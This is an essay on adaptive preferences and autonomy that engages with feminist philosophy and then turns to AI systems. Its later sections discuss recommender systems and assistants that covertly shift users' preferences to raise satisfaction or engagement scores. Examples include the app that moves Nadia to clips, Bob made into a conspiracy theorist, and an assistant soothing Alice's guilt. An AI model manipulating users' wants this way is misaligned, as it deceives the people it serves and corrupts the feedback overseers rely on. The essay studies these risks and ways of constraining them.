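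Whether the wife meets Colburn's condition depends on how she came to value obedience. She fails if her preference is an unnoticed adaptation to having few options. But suppose her parents told her every Sunday that wives should obey their husbands, gave their reasons and convinced her. She then meets the condition, because their influence did not depend on secrecy. Anyone who thinks this upbringing also undermined her judgement needs a reason other than Colburn's condition.

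A researcher could test whether the preferences of people like Irene meet Colburn's condition by giving a random half of an assistant's users a full account of how it had influenced them, then comparing how many in each half still wanted it to decide. If far fewer of the informed users did, the influence had probably depended on secrecy. If the numbers were similar, the researcher would still have to ask the informed users for their reasons, because a habit can persist after a person discovers its cause, as the craving for ice cream might.

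Many influences that people don't notice are harmless, and Colburn's condition correctly allows some of them. Psychologists have studied whether pictures of eyes make people behave more honestly. *A debunker's dilemma* argues that such pictures may just remind people of reasons to be fair, and cites an analysis of 25 studies that found the effect small and short-lived. Someone who pays for her coffee without noticing that a picture of eyes influenced her could learn about its effect and still think that paying was fair, so the influence did not have to go unnoticed.

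Other harmless influences do seem to be covert. Suppose a man loves a tune only because his neighbour used to hum it through the wall, and he would stop liking it if he found out why. On Colburn's account his preference is inauthentic, but it is hard to see what is wrong with it. Bruckner argues in *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) that Colburn has not shown that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. Colburn can answer that the man did not decide for himself to like the tune, but this seems to matter much less than whether Irene decided for herself to hand over her finances. Covertness may be a more serious fault when more of a person's life depends on the preference.

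The reason a person has a preference can also change over time. A piano teacher might encourage a shy boy by praising pieces he played badly, which would not have worked if he had known the praise was false. At thirty he plays because he loves the music. The false praise no longer explains why he plays, so his preference now seems authentic, and most people would be happy with that result. The same conclusion is less comfortable in Irene's case, where a hidden influence might have started her deferring in the first month, and two years of good advice might since have given her genuine reasons to continue.

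### Conditions on content and social standing

Some philosophers think all these tests are too easy to pass for people who have accepted their own oppression. They add what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls substantive conditions. Strong versions limit what a person can autonomously prefer, so that a preference for servility is never her own, however she came to have it. Natalie Stoljar defended such limits in her earlier work. She later argued that an autonomous person must be able to go against oppressive norms without ending up worse off, which is a condition on that person's society rather than on her preferences.

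Benson's condition is that a person must see herself as competent to answer for what she does. He describes an excitable, imaginative woman whose husband, a doctor, treats her outbursts as a mental illness. She comes to believe that she is unstable because she trusts him and the medical science of her day supports him. Her reasoning is intact, and since she seems to have good grounds for the change, she doesn't resist it. But Benson holds that she has lost her autonomy because she no longer sees herself as competent in that way.

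Marina Oshana holds that a person is autonomous only if she actually has the authority and ability to direct the important parts of her own life. Oshana says that the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy "not because she wants to be subservient, but because she is subservient". On Oshana's account, a newly released prisoner who wants to go back to jail is autonomous, provided he can think clearly, because he now runs his own life. The account is about whether a person is autonomous overall, so it does not directly say which of that person's preferences are their own.

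None of these conditions counts against the fox, the textbook example of someone with an adaptive preference, as long as he still trusts his own judgement. His dislike of grapes is not servile, and nobody rules him. His preference passes because these philosophers are concerned more with oppression than with adaptation.

The wife in Friedman's example fails a test that rules out servile preferences. She also fails Oshana's condition if her husband controls her life. But if the law protects her, she has her own money and she could leave, she may satisfy Oshana's condition while still wanting to obey him.

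Irene would fail a test that strictly rules out wanting someone else to decide, but so would a monk, and perhaps a patient who lets her surgeon choose her treatment. Benson's condition draws finer distinctions. Irene passes if she uses the assistant as she might use a good accountant, but if she defers because she has come to think her own judgement is worthless, she is in much the same position as the doctor's wife. Oshana would ask whether Irene can still take her decisions back, which Irene could test by trying to make a few herself.

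The standard objection to limits on the content of autonomous preferences is that they confuse autonomy with choosing correctly. A woman may think hard about a traditional marriage and choose it for reasons she can defend. A theory that rules out in advance that this choice is her own doesn't take into account how she made it.

Khader (2020), in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy*, raises a different objection to accounts that make decent social conditions part of autonomy. These accounts imply that oppressed people are less autonomous than their oppressors. Since autonomy normally entitles a person to run her own life, these accounts also seem to give oppressed people a weaker claim to do so. Khader gives the example of two submissive housewives who reached the same view of marriage through the same thinking. If only one lives in a country where wives can leave their husbands,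 she may be the only one who counts as autonomous.

An official who accepted such an account might do harm. Khader cites the philosopher Uma Narayan's example of women who wear the veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors partly because the women are visibly pure. If the official closed the shrine to free them, they would lose their living. Their objections would contain the information he needed, but the account would give him a reason to discount them.

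People can also follow an oppressive norm knowingly. Khader imagines Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, who straightens her hair, buys expensive clothes and asserts herself only indirectly. As a result, her colleagues think she is more competent and less hostile, and she gets better cases. She may know exactly what is unfair about this. A theory whose ideal was an autonomous life lived among equals would imply that she should act as if there were no penalties for breaking the norm.

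Some philosophers reply that it is not disrespectful to say that a person lacks autonomy, since one can say that a prisoner has no control over his day without doubting his intelligence. This is a fair reply for Oshana, but it works because the statement is about the prisoner's power and not about whether his wants are his own. Khader points out that we already have a word for what such people lack, "opportunity", and doubts that calling it autonomy adds anything. If she is right, Oshana has described a form of disempowerment, and an observer can say that a wife has little power without claiming that she doesn't know her own mind.

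### What a feed can do to a person's wants

Social media platforms use recommender systems to choose what each user sees next, mostly by predicting what will hold her attention. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) examines how these systems affect authenticity, focusing on volitional alignment and self-understanding. Volitional alignment, as in Frankfurt's theory, means acting on desires that one wholeheartedly endorses. Self-understanding matters because a person who misjudges herself may endorse desires that don't suit her.

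Brown argues that feeds do badly on alignment because they rely on behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people endorse. Suppose a man scrolling through his feed stops at a video for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos, or think them a waste of time, or have watched this one out of hatred. He may not have watched it at all, because his wife was talking to him. A system that records only the twelve seconds can't distinguish these cases and will probably show him more of the same.

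Brown also cites a 2022 experiment in which the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their own screen time that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to, 78% of participants set binding limits and kept them until the final weeks of the study. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. Many of these people evidently did not approve of how much they used their phones, and the endorsement test detects this. It can do so only because the apps had changed people's behavior without persuading them that the time was well spent.

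Brown thinks feeds can also help people understand themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending stories and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. The recommendations led her to question her sexuality, but she reached her own answer. If that answer would stand even after she learned exactly how the companies had chosen the recommendations, her new view of herself passes the endorsement, historical and covert-influence tests.

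His invented character Farah is less fortunate. She is a progressive Muslim from a conservative family, and her feed is full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, is annoyed with herself, and decides to see less of her relatives. But the system may have shown her these posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live.

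Farah approves of her decision, so it passes the endorsement test. It would probably fail Christman's test, because she would be dismayed to learn that a postcode had led her to avoid her family. It seems to fail Colburn's too, since the posts had this effect only because she didn't know why she was seeing them. That influence was covert even though nobody intended to mislead her.

Brown recommends giving users more control over their feeds and better explanations of them. A platform could ask people what they want to see, or let them tell a chatbot in ordinary language. Explanations would have to be specific, because telling Farah that "users like you" enjoyed a post would not help unless she knew whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her address.

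He acknowledges that engineers do not yet know how to explain the most complex recommender systems in terms users can follow, and that many users ignore the controls they already have. He also acknowledges that control can work against self-understanding. If House had chosen everything she saw, she might never have come across the recommendations that made her think.

### When the influence reaches the approval

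Suppose Irene's assistant recommends the cheaper of two flats, with an accurate note explaining that the assistant listed that flat's advantages first because Irene is more likely to accept a suggestion presented that way. She reads the note, looks at both flats again, decides that she doesn't mind the nudge, and still prefers the cheaper one.

Her preference passes the endorsement test because she approves of it. It passes Christman's test because she knows how it arose and isn't alienated from it, and Colburn's because the influence still worked after she learned about it. But the note has to state the real cause, and she has to read and understand it. A sentence in terms of service that nobody reads would leave the influence hidden.

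Disclosure does much less to satisfy the substantive conditions. The note gives Irene no power over the company that runs the assistant, and it can't restore her confidence if she has stopped believing she can choose a flat by herself.

The case is different if the assistant can also change what Irene approves of. Over two years of conversation, it might teach her that sensible people delegate, that second thoughts are a form of anxiety and that it doesn't matter where a preference comes from. She would then approve of deferring to it, just as she would approve of deciding for herself if it had taught her to admire self-reliance. She passes the endorsement test either way, so passing doesn't show whether the preference is hers. The wife's upbringing had shaped what she approved of in a similar way, but parents usually have to teach a child much the same values as their neighbours do, while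 an assistant could adjust its lessons to one person.

| Test | Influence that Irene knows about and accepts | Influence that has also shaped what she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Passes | Passes whatever she has come to prefer |
| History, judged by her present reaction | Passes | Passes if she has also learned not to mind |
| History, judged by how she would have reacted at the time | Passes if she would not have resisted | Fails if her earlier self would have resisted |
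| No covert influence | Passes | Fails if the change in what she accepts depended on secrecy |
| Content or social standing | Depends on her self-trust and her power | Depends on her self-trust and her power |

Colburn's test holds up better here, but only if it is applied to Irene's approval as well as to her preference. Suppose that in the first year, the assistant uses flattery she doesn't notice to make her relaxed about being influenced. In the second, it tells her openly how it is steering her choices, and she doesn't object. An auditor who looked only at the second year would find nothing hidden. To discover the covert influence, he would need records from the first year, or a description of what Irene would have objected to before she began using the assistant.

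## Whether adaptation is the fault, and who may judge

Colburn's test for whether a preference is a person's own comes closer than the other tests to treating adaptation as a fault in itself. Dorsey (2018) argues in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* that adaptation is never the fault. He takes no position on whether the usual examples of adaptive preferences are troubling, but claims that if they are, something other than adaptation must explain why.

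### The would-be trumpeter

Dorsey's example is a would-be trumpeter who comes to love the trombone. Suppose the school band had no trumpets left, so the teacher gave her a trombone, and ten years later she wouldn't swap it for a trumpet. Her preference is adaptive if it arose partly because she thought she couldn't have a trumpet, but it is hard to see anything wrong with it.

Anyone who thinks that adaptive preferences are defective has to say what the defect is. Dorsey sets two conditions for a good explanation:

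1. It must show how adaptation differs from ordinary upbringing. People get many of their tastes from circumstances they did not choose, such as what their parents cooked, and nobody discounts those tastes.
2. It must make adaptation itself relevant. If a preference would be just as bad had it arisen in some other way, adaptation is not what is wrong with it.

He applies these conditions to three explanations. One is that people who adapt come to want things that are objectively bad for them. In a standard example, discussed at length in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020), a woman in a patriarchal community goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Hunger harms her, but it would harm her just as much if she had started fasting after reading a book about it, so this explanation fails the second condition.

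Another explanation, that people who adapt lose autonomy because their circumstances have settled what they want, fails the first condition. Circumstances also settle which language a child speaks and which dishes remind her of home. A critic could instead require people to reflect on their preferences and approve of them. But the trombonist would easily pass, and someone who had never thought about why she likes her mother's cooking might fail, so the requirement would have little to do with adaptation.

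The last explanation is that someone who adapts is biased toward the likely, favouring an option because she can expect to get it rather than because it is better. This keeps adaptation relevant, since adapting means responding to what seems available. But a boy in Glasgow may love football rather than baseball for much the same reason. If this bias makes a preference faulty, his and the trombonist's are faulty too. A critic who faults only the hungry woman's preference needs some further fact to explain the difference, and that fact will probably be her hunger or the way her community treats her.

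Critics of adaptation could still reply that it might be a fault only when combined with deprivation or injustice, just as a sleeping pill can be harmless by itself but dangerous before a long drive. To answer this, Dorsey has to show that the deprivation or injustice would be just as bad without the adaptation. Whether he can depends on which theory he is answering.

His argument also does not affect Sen's point about measurement. Suppose the band teacher surveys her brass players and finds that they all like their instruments. This does not show that she shared the instruments out fairly, because players who didn't get the instrument they wanted may have grown fond of the one they got. The survey can be a poor guide to who had a choice even if nothing is wrong with any of their preferences.

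### In defence of wanting less

Some philosophers go further than Dorsey and argue that adapting is often a good idea. Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. As Breakey explains, Bruckner counts an adaptive preference as rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She need not have acquired the preference autonomously, as long as she could autonomously keep it.

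Breakey supports this with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis relentlessly as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. As an adult, she is free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would take something valuable from her, however badly her parents behaved.

Bruckner's test has the same weakness as other tests based on approval, because the hungry woman could pass it by wholeheartedly approving of going without food. The test is better for deciding what a person has reason to do than whether others have treated her well. For example, Amy has every reason to play tennis this afternoon, even though her parents wronged her.

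Breakey defends one way of adapting, which he calls Hellenistic Adaptation after the Stoics and Epicureans. A person gives up a want because, in her situation, having that want does not make her happy. He argues that hopeless wants bring disappointment, make a person anxious about things she can't control, are often unpleasant to feel, and compete with wants she could satisfy.

The Stoics had another reason for wanting less. Epictetus, who had been a slave, taught that anyone who can grant or withhold what you want is your master. On this view, wanting less takes power away from other people. A landlord can't bribe a tenant with a better flat if she doesn't want one, but he can still raise her rent or evict her. Wanting less removes only the part of his power that worked through her desires.

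Breakey thinks Sen and Nussbaum often describe resignation rather than adaptation. Vasanti, an abused wife Nussbaum writes about, never came to prefer the abuse. In Breakey's account, resigned people have learned that nothing they do helps, or that their happiness doesn't count, so they stop acting on their wants.

This difference leads Breakey to suggest that some control over one's life may be a need that no one can adapt away. People seem able to adapt to many hardships, but they tend to become helpless when they have little control over anything. If he is right, a powerless population would be visibly passive and unhappy, and an observer would have less reason to worry about hidden losses. He offers this only as a hint, though, and it fits some kinds of power better than others. A person who can't affect whether she eats or is beaten will notice every day, but Greta never used the vote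 she lost, so she can live without noticing that it is gone.

Breakey also limits what an adaptive preference can justify. A woman in a society that penalises working wives may reasonably decide that she does not want a job. But her reasons concern her own situation, so they do not show that her daughters should not work. He concludes that other people should respect her preference when deciding how to treat her, but should not use it to decide what opportunities other women get.

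The philosopher Rosa Terlazzo draws a similar distinction within a single life, arguing that one preference can be good for a person's later self and bad for her earlier self. Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl wants to study marine biology, but her family takes her out of school to run their shop. At forty she loves the shop and has no interest in the sea. Running the shop is now better for her than a degree would be, because her experience has changed what she values. But she still lost something at fifteen, because her family cut her off from the person she might have become.

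On Terlazzo's view, the shopkeeper's contentment does not excuse her family for wronging her, but it is not worthless either. Her view leaves open whether the shopkeeper's life as a whole went better or worse than it would have gone as a biologist. Answering that would require weighing a biologist's values against a shopkeeper's, and neither the shopkeeper nor the biologist she might have been could do so from a neutral position.

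### Khader's definition

Serene Khader keeps the concept of adaptive preference but narrows it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book, she wanted a definition that does not cast doubt on the autonomy of oppressed people. She sees them as agents who choose reasonably from the few options they have. On her definition, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it meets three conditions:

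- It conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, for instance with her health.
- She formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing.
- It would probably change if her conditions improved and she had a chance to think it over.

Under Khader's definition, the trombonist's preference is not adaptive, and neither is the fox's unless he needs the grapes to stay healthy. The hungry woman's may well be. The definition meets Dorsey's condition about upbringing because most people's tastes in food or music do them no harm, so they do not count as adaptive.

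Khader's definition does less well on Dorsey's other condition. A second woman might eat just as little because she has an ascetic temperament, although she grew up in comfort among people who urged her to eat. The two women are equally malnourished, but only the first has an adaptive preference on Khader's definition. The harm therefore comes from the hunger, not the adaptation, as Dorsey would say.

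But the two women need different help. Better conditions and a chance to talk would probably change what the first one wants but do nothing for the second. A doctor asks whether a cough comes from smoking or an infection for the same reason, even if both coughs are equally unpleasant. Khader's definition is therefore still useful, despite Dorsey's argument, as a guide to what might help, but it doesn't explain why a preference is bad.

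### Enoch and the stolen grapes

Enoch argues that adaptive preferences are defective because of their history. He distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. A person has sovereignty over a matter if she has the last word on it, and nonalienation to the extent that her own deep commitments determine what happens. He argues that someone who acts on a preference shaped by injustice still has the last word, but is more like another person's pawn, because her action does not express her own commitments in the way that makes autonomy valuable.

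The fox in the fable has suffered no injustice, so his preference does not have this defect. In Enoch's changed version, the fox could easily have reached the grapes and was entitled to them, but Aesop took them away because he needed a plot. If the fox then stops wanting grapes, his new preference is not fully autonomous.

Injustice has to play the right kind of role in forming a preference. Enoch imagines that someone kidnaps him and keeps him for years in a room with a piano and not much else, and that he still loves playing after his release. The kidnapping was a grave injustice and helped cause the preference, but its injustice has almost nothing to do with why he likes the piano. Enoch admits he can't say exactly when an injustice and a preference are linked in the right way.

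The defect also comes in degrees. A preference is less autonomous if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part in forming it. A person can later make the preference her own, perhaps by understanding how injustice shaped it and endorsing it anyway.

Enoch's account explains how troubling preferences differ from those formed by an ordinary upbringing, unless the upbringing was itself unjust. He accepts that many preferences in an unjust society may be less than fully autonomous, which he finds sad but plausible. Dorsey's other condition is again harder to meet, as Enoch's example of a poorly paid Walmart employee shows. The man votes as he does because he believes he lives in a land of unlimited opportunity, a belief encouraged by an unjust social order. His vote does not express autonomy, even though he may not have adapted to anything. So the fault is injustice, and adaptation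 is one of several ways injustice can affect what a person wants. Enoch could accept this, since he doesn't think adaptation by itself makes a preference less autonomous.

Enoch thinks there is often something irrational about adaptation as such. Suppose a teenager wants above all to compose, learns that she lacks the talent, and takes up philosophy. She has not adapted if she merely prefers philosophy to law, as she always did, but she has if she now prefers it even to the career in music she would have had with more talent. If her only reason for this new preference is that it hurts to go on wanting music, that gives her a reason to get rid of the desire, but it isn't evidence that philosophy is the better career. Enoch compares her to someone who accepts money to believe that the number of stars is even.

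This objection withstands Dorsey's argument better than the others do. It concerns adaptation itself, and an ordinary upbringing need not involve reasons of this kind. But the criticism is mild. Enoch says that such a person may not be blameworthy, that she is no less autonomous, and that adapting may be the best thing she could do. The objection does not apply to the trombonist if she came to love the trombone for its sound.

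### Preferences that a system creates and then satisfies

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, raises two objections to Enoch. The first is a counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society prizes self-sufficiency, but he can't stop the attacks and police intimidation alone, so he reluctantly joins an activist group. Over time, working with the others becomes part of what gives his life meaning. He would now rather defeat homophobia with them, even if he could do it alone. Oppression produced this preference by closing off the alternative, yet Pettigrew hesitates to call it nonautonomous.

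Enoch could reply that the man has made the preference his own. That may be right, but then an observer who knows about the oppression must also find out what the man has since done with it.

Pettigrew's other objection is that Enoch's account may be circular. He imagines a society in which the roles open to women involve caring for others, and those open to men reward self-interest. Women grow up moderately altruistic and men moderately self-centred, so everyone gets a role that suits them. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether it satisfies people's preferences, leaving out any that are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's account, whether the preferences are adaptive in the bad way depends on whether the society is oppressive. Pettigrew thinks these questions may have no answer, rather than one that is hard to find.

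Enoch can avoid the circle if some injustices do not depend on what people want. If a law barring women from roles that men hold violates women's rights, it does so whether or not any woman wants such a role, and Enoch can then ask how far the law shaped women's preferences. He says that people can often rely on clear cases of injustice without settling a whole theory of justice. But if the law is equal and only custom and encouragement steer people into their roles, Pettigrew's problem remains.

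In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Pettigrew suggests looking at the mechanism that formed a preference. Suppose you offer a guest an ornament because your family punished you whenever you wanted anything for yourself. You sincerely want him to have it, but he still seems to do wrong by taking it. Pettigrew contrasts this with Holt, who never wanted children and had one only because of pressure from a partner and an unjust society. Raising the child changed Holt, who came to see games that had looked dull and repetitive as a way of forming a bond. If Holt now agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective.

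Both preferences arose under unjust pressure. Pettigrew distinguishes them by how much room each person had to exercise agency. Your family's punishments left you little room to decide whether to be selfless. Pressure forced Holt into close contact with a child, but Holt could still decide what to make of it. Some pressures leave people free to think but deny them the means to do so, as when a society teaches from every side that only productive lives have value.

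Pettigrew's proposal fits the trombonist, who came to love her instrument by playing it. An observer can also use it to ask whether Walter learned something that changed his mind about the meetings. He changed his mind after two years away from them, so he can't have learned anything new by attending, but he could have learned something from his free evenings.

### Who gets to make the diagnosis

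All these theories require someone to decide that another person's preference is defective, and people have often made that judgement badly. Elizabeth Barnes argues that when disabled people say they value their lives as they are, others often dismiss this as mere adaptation without good grounds. She calls this a testimonial injustice, meaning that prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves.

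The diagnosis is easy to misuse because an observer can assume what it is supposed to prove. If he is already sure that deafness is a misfortune, he will take a deaf woman's contentment as a sign of adaptation, and no deaf person's testimony could change his mind. Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ..." Reasoning?*, quotes Barnes's comparison with the 1950s, when most people thought it common sense that being gay was less good than being straight. A psychiatrist of the time could have explained away a happy gay man's account of his life in the same way.

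Marsh is sympathetic to Barnes but asks how far testimony about valuing a disability supports conclusions about well-being, since a person may value something that makes her life harder. The colostomy patients, for example, were about as happy as other people but still wanted to be rid of the condition. Taking testimony seriously therefore includes asking people both how happy they are and whether they would rather be without the condition.

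Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, argues that writers confuse the complaint that an adaptive preference is a poor guide to the person's own interests with the complaint that it is a poor guide to just policy. Begon thinks only the first complaint implies that the preference is irrational. Suppose a deaf man never goes to council meetings, which have no interpreter, and has stopped wanting to. His choice may be sensible, but the council would still be wrong to cite his lack of interest as a reason not to hire an interpreter. It can accept this without thinking that he has misjudged his own interests.

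### Doubting, offering and overriding

An observer who finds that someone has adapted may take this as a reason to doubt her report of satisfaction, offer her more options, or override her choice. The charge of paternalism is strongest against overriding her choice. People who object to the whole concept of adaptive preferences often have overriding in mind, while people who defend it are often thinking of doubting the report.

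A calculation shows why the evidence needed differs. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is correct, *B* the benefit of acting on it if it is correct, and *H* the harm of acting on it if it is wrong. Acting is worthwhile on average only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently *p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*). The figures below are invented, and *B* is 4 in every row.

| Use of the finding | What it would mean for Walter | *H* | *p* must exceed |
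|---|---|---|---|
| Doubting a report | The surveyor does not count his satisfaction as proof that he lost nothing | 1 | 20% |
| Offering options | The landlord gives him back his vote | 2 | 33% |
| Overriding a choice | The landlord makes him attend meetings | 16 | 80% |

To doubt a report, a surveyor needs only a reasonable chance that the person would say the same thing whether or not she had lost something. The surveyor can therefore look for other evidence without thinking that Walter is wrong about the meetings. But doubting people can harm them, and Barnes complains that the harm grows each time officials disbelieve the same group. Doubting Walter's report also does not justify assuming that he is secretly miserable.

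To justify offering people more options, someone has to show that an option is missing and that people might reasonably want it, but not that anyone's present preference is defective. Enoch explains why contentment doesn't justify leaving things as they are. A woman in a polygamous community may marry as a third wife because her only alternative is to stay single and be despised. She has consented to marrying rather than staying single, but not to having only those two choices.

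The new option must add to the ones people already have. Taking away an option they already use, even in the hope of freeing them, can leave them worse off, as in the example of the women who depend on a shrine for their income. Enoch says that taking away someone's best available option without changing the conditions that made it the best adds insult to injury.

Overriding a choice requires much more justification. Enoch concludes that when injustice has shaped a preference, the usual reason for respecting a choice based on it weakens and may disappear. He calls this conclusion dangerous, but insists that it only removes one objection to interfering. Anyone who wants to interfere still needs a positive reason, such as serious harm.

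She must also establish that the person really adapted rather than chose the best of a bad set of options, that injustice played a large part, and that the person has not since made the preference her own. These facts are hard to discover, and the inquiry could itself be an intolerable intrusion into a marriage or a faith. Interference often fails or does damage of its own. Even if it would work, it takes the final decision away from the person, so it attacks her sovereignty however her preference arose. Enoch left the question of how much weight to give that objection to later work. In Walter's case, the argument for overriding his preference fails at the first step, because missing a meeting about a roof does him no serious harm.

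Khader would address the problem of authority by making the diagnosis together with the people it concerns, an approach she calls deliberative perfectionism. It is perfectionist because it holds that some conditions, such as being well fed, are good for people whatever they currently want. It is deliberative because people from different cultures should work out together what flourishing requires, and those whose preferences are in question should help decide what, if anything, to do about them.

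An aid worker who followed this approach would be suspicious of the hungry woman's preference but would not draw a conclusion from it yet. She would assume that the woman, like most people, wants to flourish, and would ask what would happen if she ate more. If the woman answered that her in-laws would throw her out, she would be making the best of a bad situation, and would need protection or an income of her own rather than advice about self-respect. If she said instead that a wife's hunger doesn't matter, the aid worker might introduce her to women nearby who had come to think otherwise, and let her make up her own mind.

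Consultation can go wrong too. If the aid worker controls a food budget, the woman has a reason to say what the aid worker wants to hear, just as Scott's field hands flattered their masters. What the woman eats after the aid worker leaves is better evidence of what she wants.

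## How AI systems can shape the preferences they are judged by

Even honest answers can mislead a company that judges its software by asking users how satisfied they are, because the software may have changed what those users want.

The recommender systems behind social media feeds score each item by how likely a user is to click on it, finish it or like it, according to summer-school slides from CAIML (2026), an AI centre at TU Wien. Researchers usually judge these systems by the same kind of behaviour. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) reports that the dominant method treats what users do as the "ground truth" for their satisfaction. A system can do well on this measure either by finding what a user already wants or by getting her to want something that is easier to supply.

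### Ten weeks of documentaries or clips

Suppose Nadia watches history documentaries on a video app, and each week she truthfully reports how satisfied she is on a scale from 0 to 1. If the app keeps finding documentaries for her, she reports 0.7 every week, for a total of 7 over ten weeks.

The app could instead move her towards short clips. For two weeks it mixes clips with documentaries, and she reports a satisfaction of only 0.5 each week. By the third week she prefers clips, which the app can supply endlessly, and she reports 0.95 in each of the remaining eight weeks. Her total is 2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.95 = 8.6, so a system that maximises her reported satisfaction will move her to clips.

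Nadia might have objected if anyone had asked her in the first week. Suppose she would then have valued a week of nothing but clips at 0.3. By her original tastes, the ten weeks are worth 2 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4, less than half of what she would have got from documentaries. The app never measures this value, and by the tenth week her tastes have changed, so she would no longer give the same figure.

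All of Nadia's reports are true, so a more accurate survey would not help. If engineers train the system by trial and error and keep whatever raises the ten-week total, they will keep the version that changes her tastes, even if no one at the company intends to change them.

Her liking for clips is a preference shift, a change in what she wants that comes from interacting with the system. It would also be an adaptive preference if she came to like clips partly because she thought the app had nothing longer to offer, but not if she knew she could find a documentary in a few seconds.

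### Whose preferences should set the score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, starting from the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice. At each step the world is in some state and the system takes an action. A transition rule then determines the next state, and a reward function gives a number for how good the step was. The aim is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

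In the standard model, the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on θ, which stands for the person's current preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule determines both the next state of the world and the next θ, so an action can change how the person judges later actions. Nadia has one θ when she loves documentaries and another when she loves clips.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first showing at −100, but it changes his preferences, and he rates each later one at +100. His running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead does best by showing him conspiracy theories every time. That is the right policy according to his new preferences, but his original ones favor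 never showing him any. The researchers call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best by every set of preferences the person could come to have.

A designer therefore has to choose whether the score uses the preferences a person has at the start, at each step, or at the end. The table gives Nadia's totals, assuming that after the change she would value the two mixed weeks at 0.6 each.

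| Preferences used | Documentaries | Move to clips | What this permits | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 7 | 3.4 | Holding people to wants they would have outgrown | Changes that score badly by a person's starting wants |
| Current | 7 | 8.6 | Changes she dislikes at first, if later satisfaction makes up for them | Changes that cost more satisfaction than they bring |
| Final | 7 | 8.8 | Any change she ends up approving of, however it came about | Changes she ends up regretting |

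Scoring a system by the user's initial preferences protects Nadia, but it works badly for someone who starts out wanting the wrong thing. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring begins, the highest-scoring policy keeps him one, and makes him one again if he ever stops. A therapy chatbot that follows a patient's first-day preferences may encourage unhealthy habits of thought that he would later have questioned.

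Judging a system by people's initial preferences does not stop it from changing people, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

A system has the most freedom to influence people when it is scored by their final preferences. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for fast food. If the assistant's score depends on how satisfied she ends up, it may score higher by soothing her worries about her health until she eats fast food without guilt. Carroll and colleagues think training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this kind of scoring. Designing feeds to maximise engagement over time is more like scoring by current preferences.

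A system that planned only three weeks ahead would leave Nadia's tastes alone, because moving her to clips gives a higher total only from the fourth week, when it reaches 2.9 against 2.8 for documentaries. But a system with a short horizon also ignores delayed harms. If it looks only one step ahead, it counts the click that clickbait gets but not the user's later loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring and found that each either permits influence that people might object to or is too cautious to be much use. One that they devised, ParetoUD, allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Suppose that without the app Nadia would watch television, worth 5 over ten weeks by either set of tastes, and that a lover of clips would value ten weeks of documentaries at 4. The app then may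 not show her only documentaries, because a clip-lover would prefer television, even though Nadia has not become one. It could show her six documentaries for every four clips, which would be worth 5.4 by her present tastes and 6.2 by a clip-lover's. There is no such compromise for Bob, so the system can only leave him alone.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models assistants that hold people to their past values. Each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values, updates it gradually, and pulls the user back towards it. People use an assistant more when its estimate matches their values. They can therefore fall into "trust traps", relying heavily on an assistant that agrees with them even though circumstances have changed and the shared values no longer serve them well. Heavy use, like contentment, then shows only that the user and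 the assistant agree. The model counts values as serving people well if they fit the surrounding society, which is unfair to anyone who is right to resist that society. The paper acknowledges that resistance is sometimes a moral necessity.

### Limits on how far a system may change someone

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on Carroll and colleagues' model but argue that it leaves out conflict within a person. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Nadia may want another clip while also aiming to finish a history course, thinking of herself as someone who finishes things, and valuing knowledge. A single score tends to favour the layer that is easiest to observe, which on a video app is usually the short-term want.

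Their model also tracks a person's beliefs separately from her preferences. And it separates what the system does from how designers present it, such as whether the next video starts by itself. The system tries to improve her well-being, which it can only estimate, and five constraints limit how it may change her in the process:

- **Inner coherence:** conflict between the layers of her preferences must stay below a set limit.
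- **Reflective endorsement:** when she looks back at the end, her dissatisfaction with what happened must stay below a set limit.
- **Bounded influence:** her preferences must stay close to what they would have been under a baseline, such as no intervention or, for a teaching program, a human tutor.
- **Epistemic integrity:** the system must not be likely to increase factual errors that affect what she wants.
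- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it must keep her options open.

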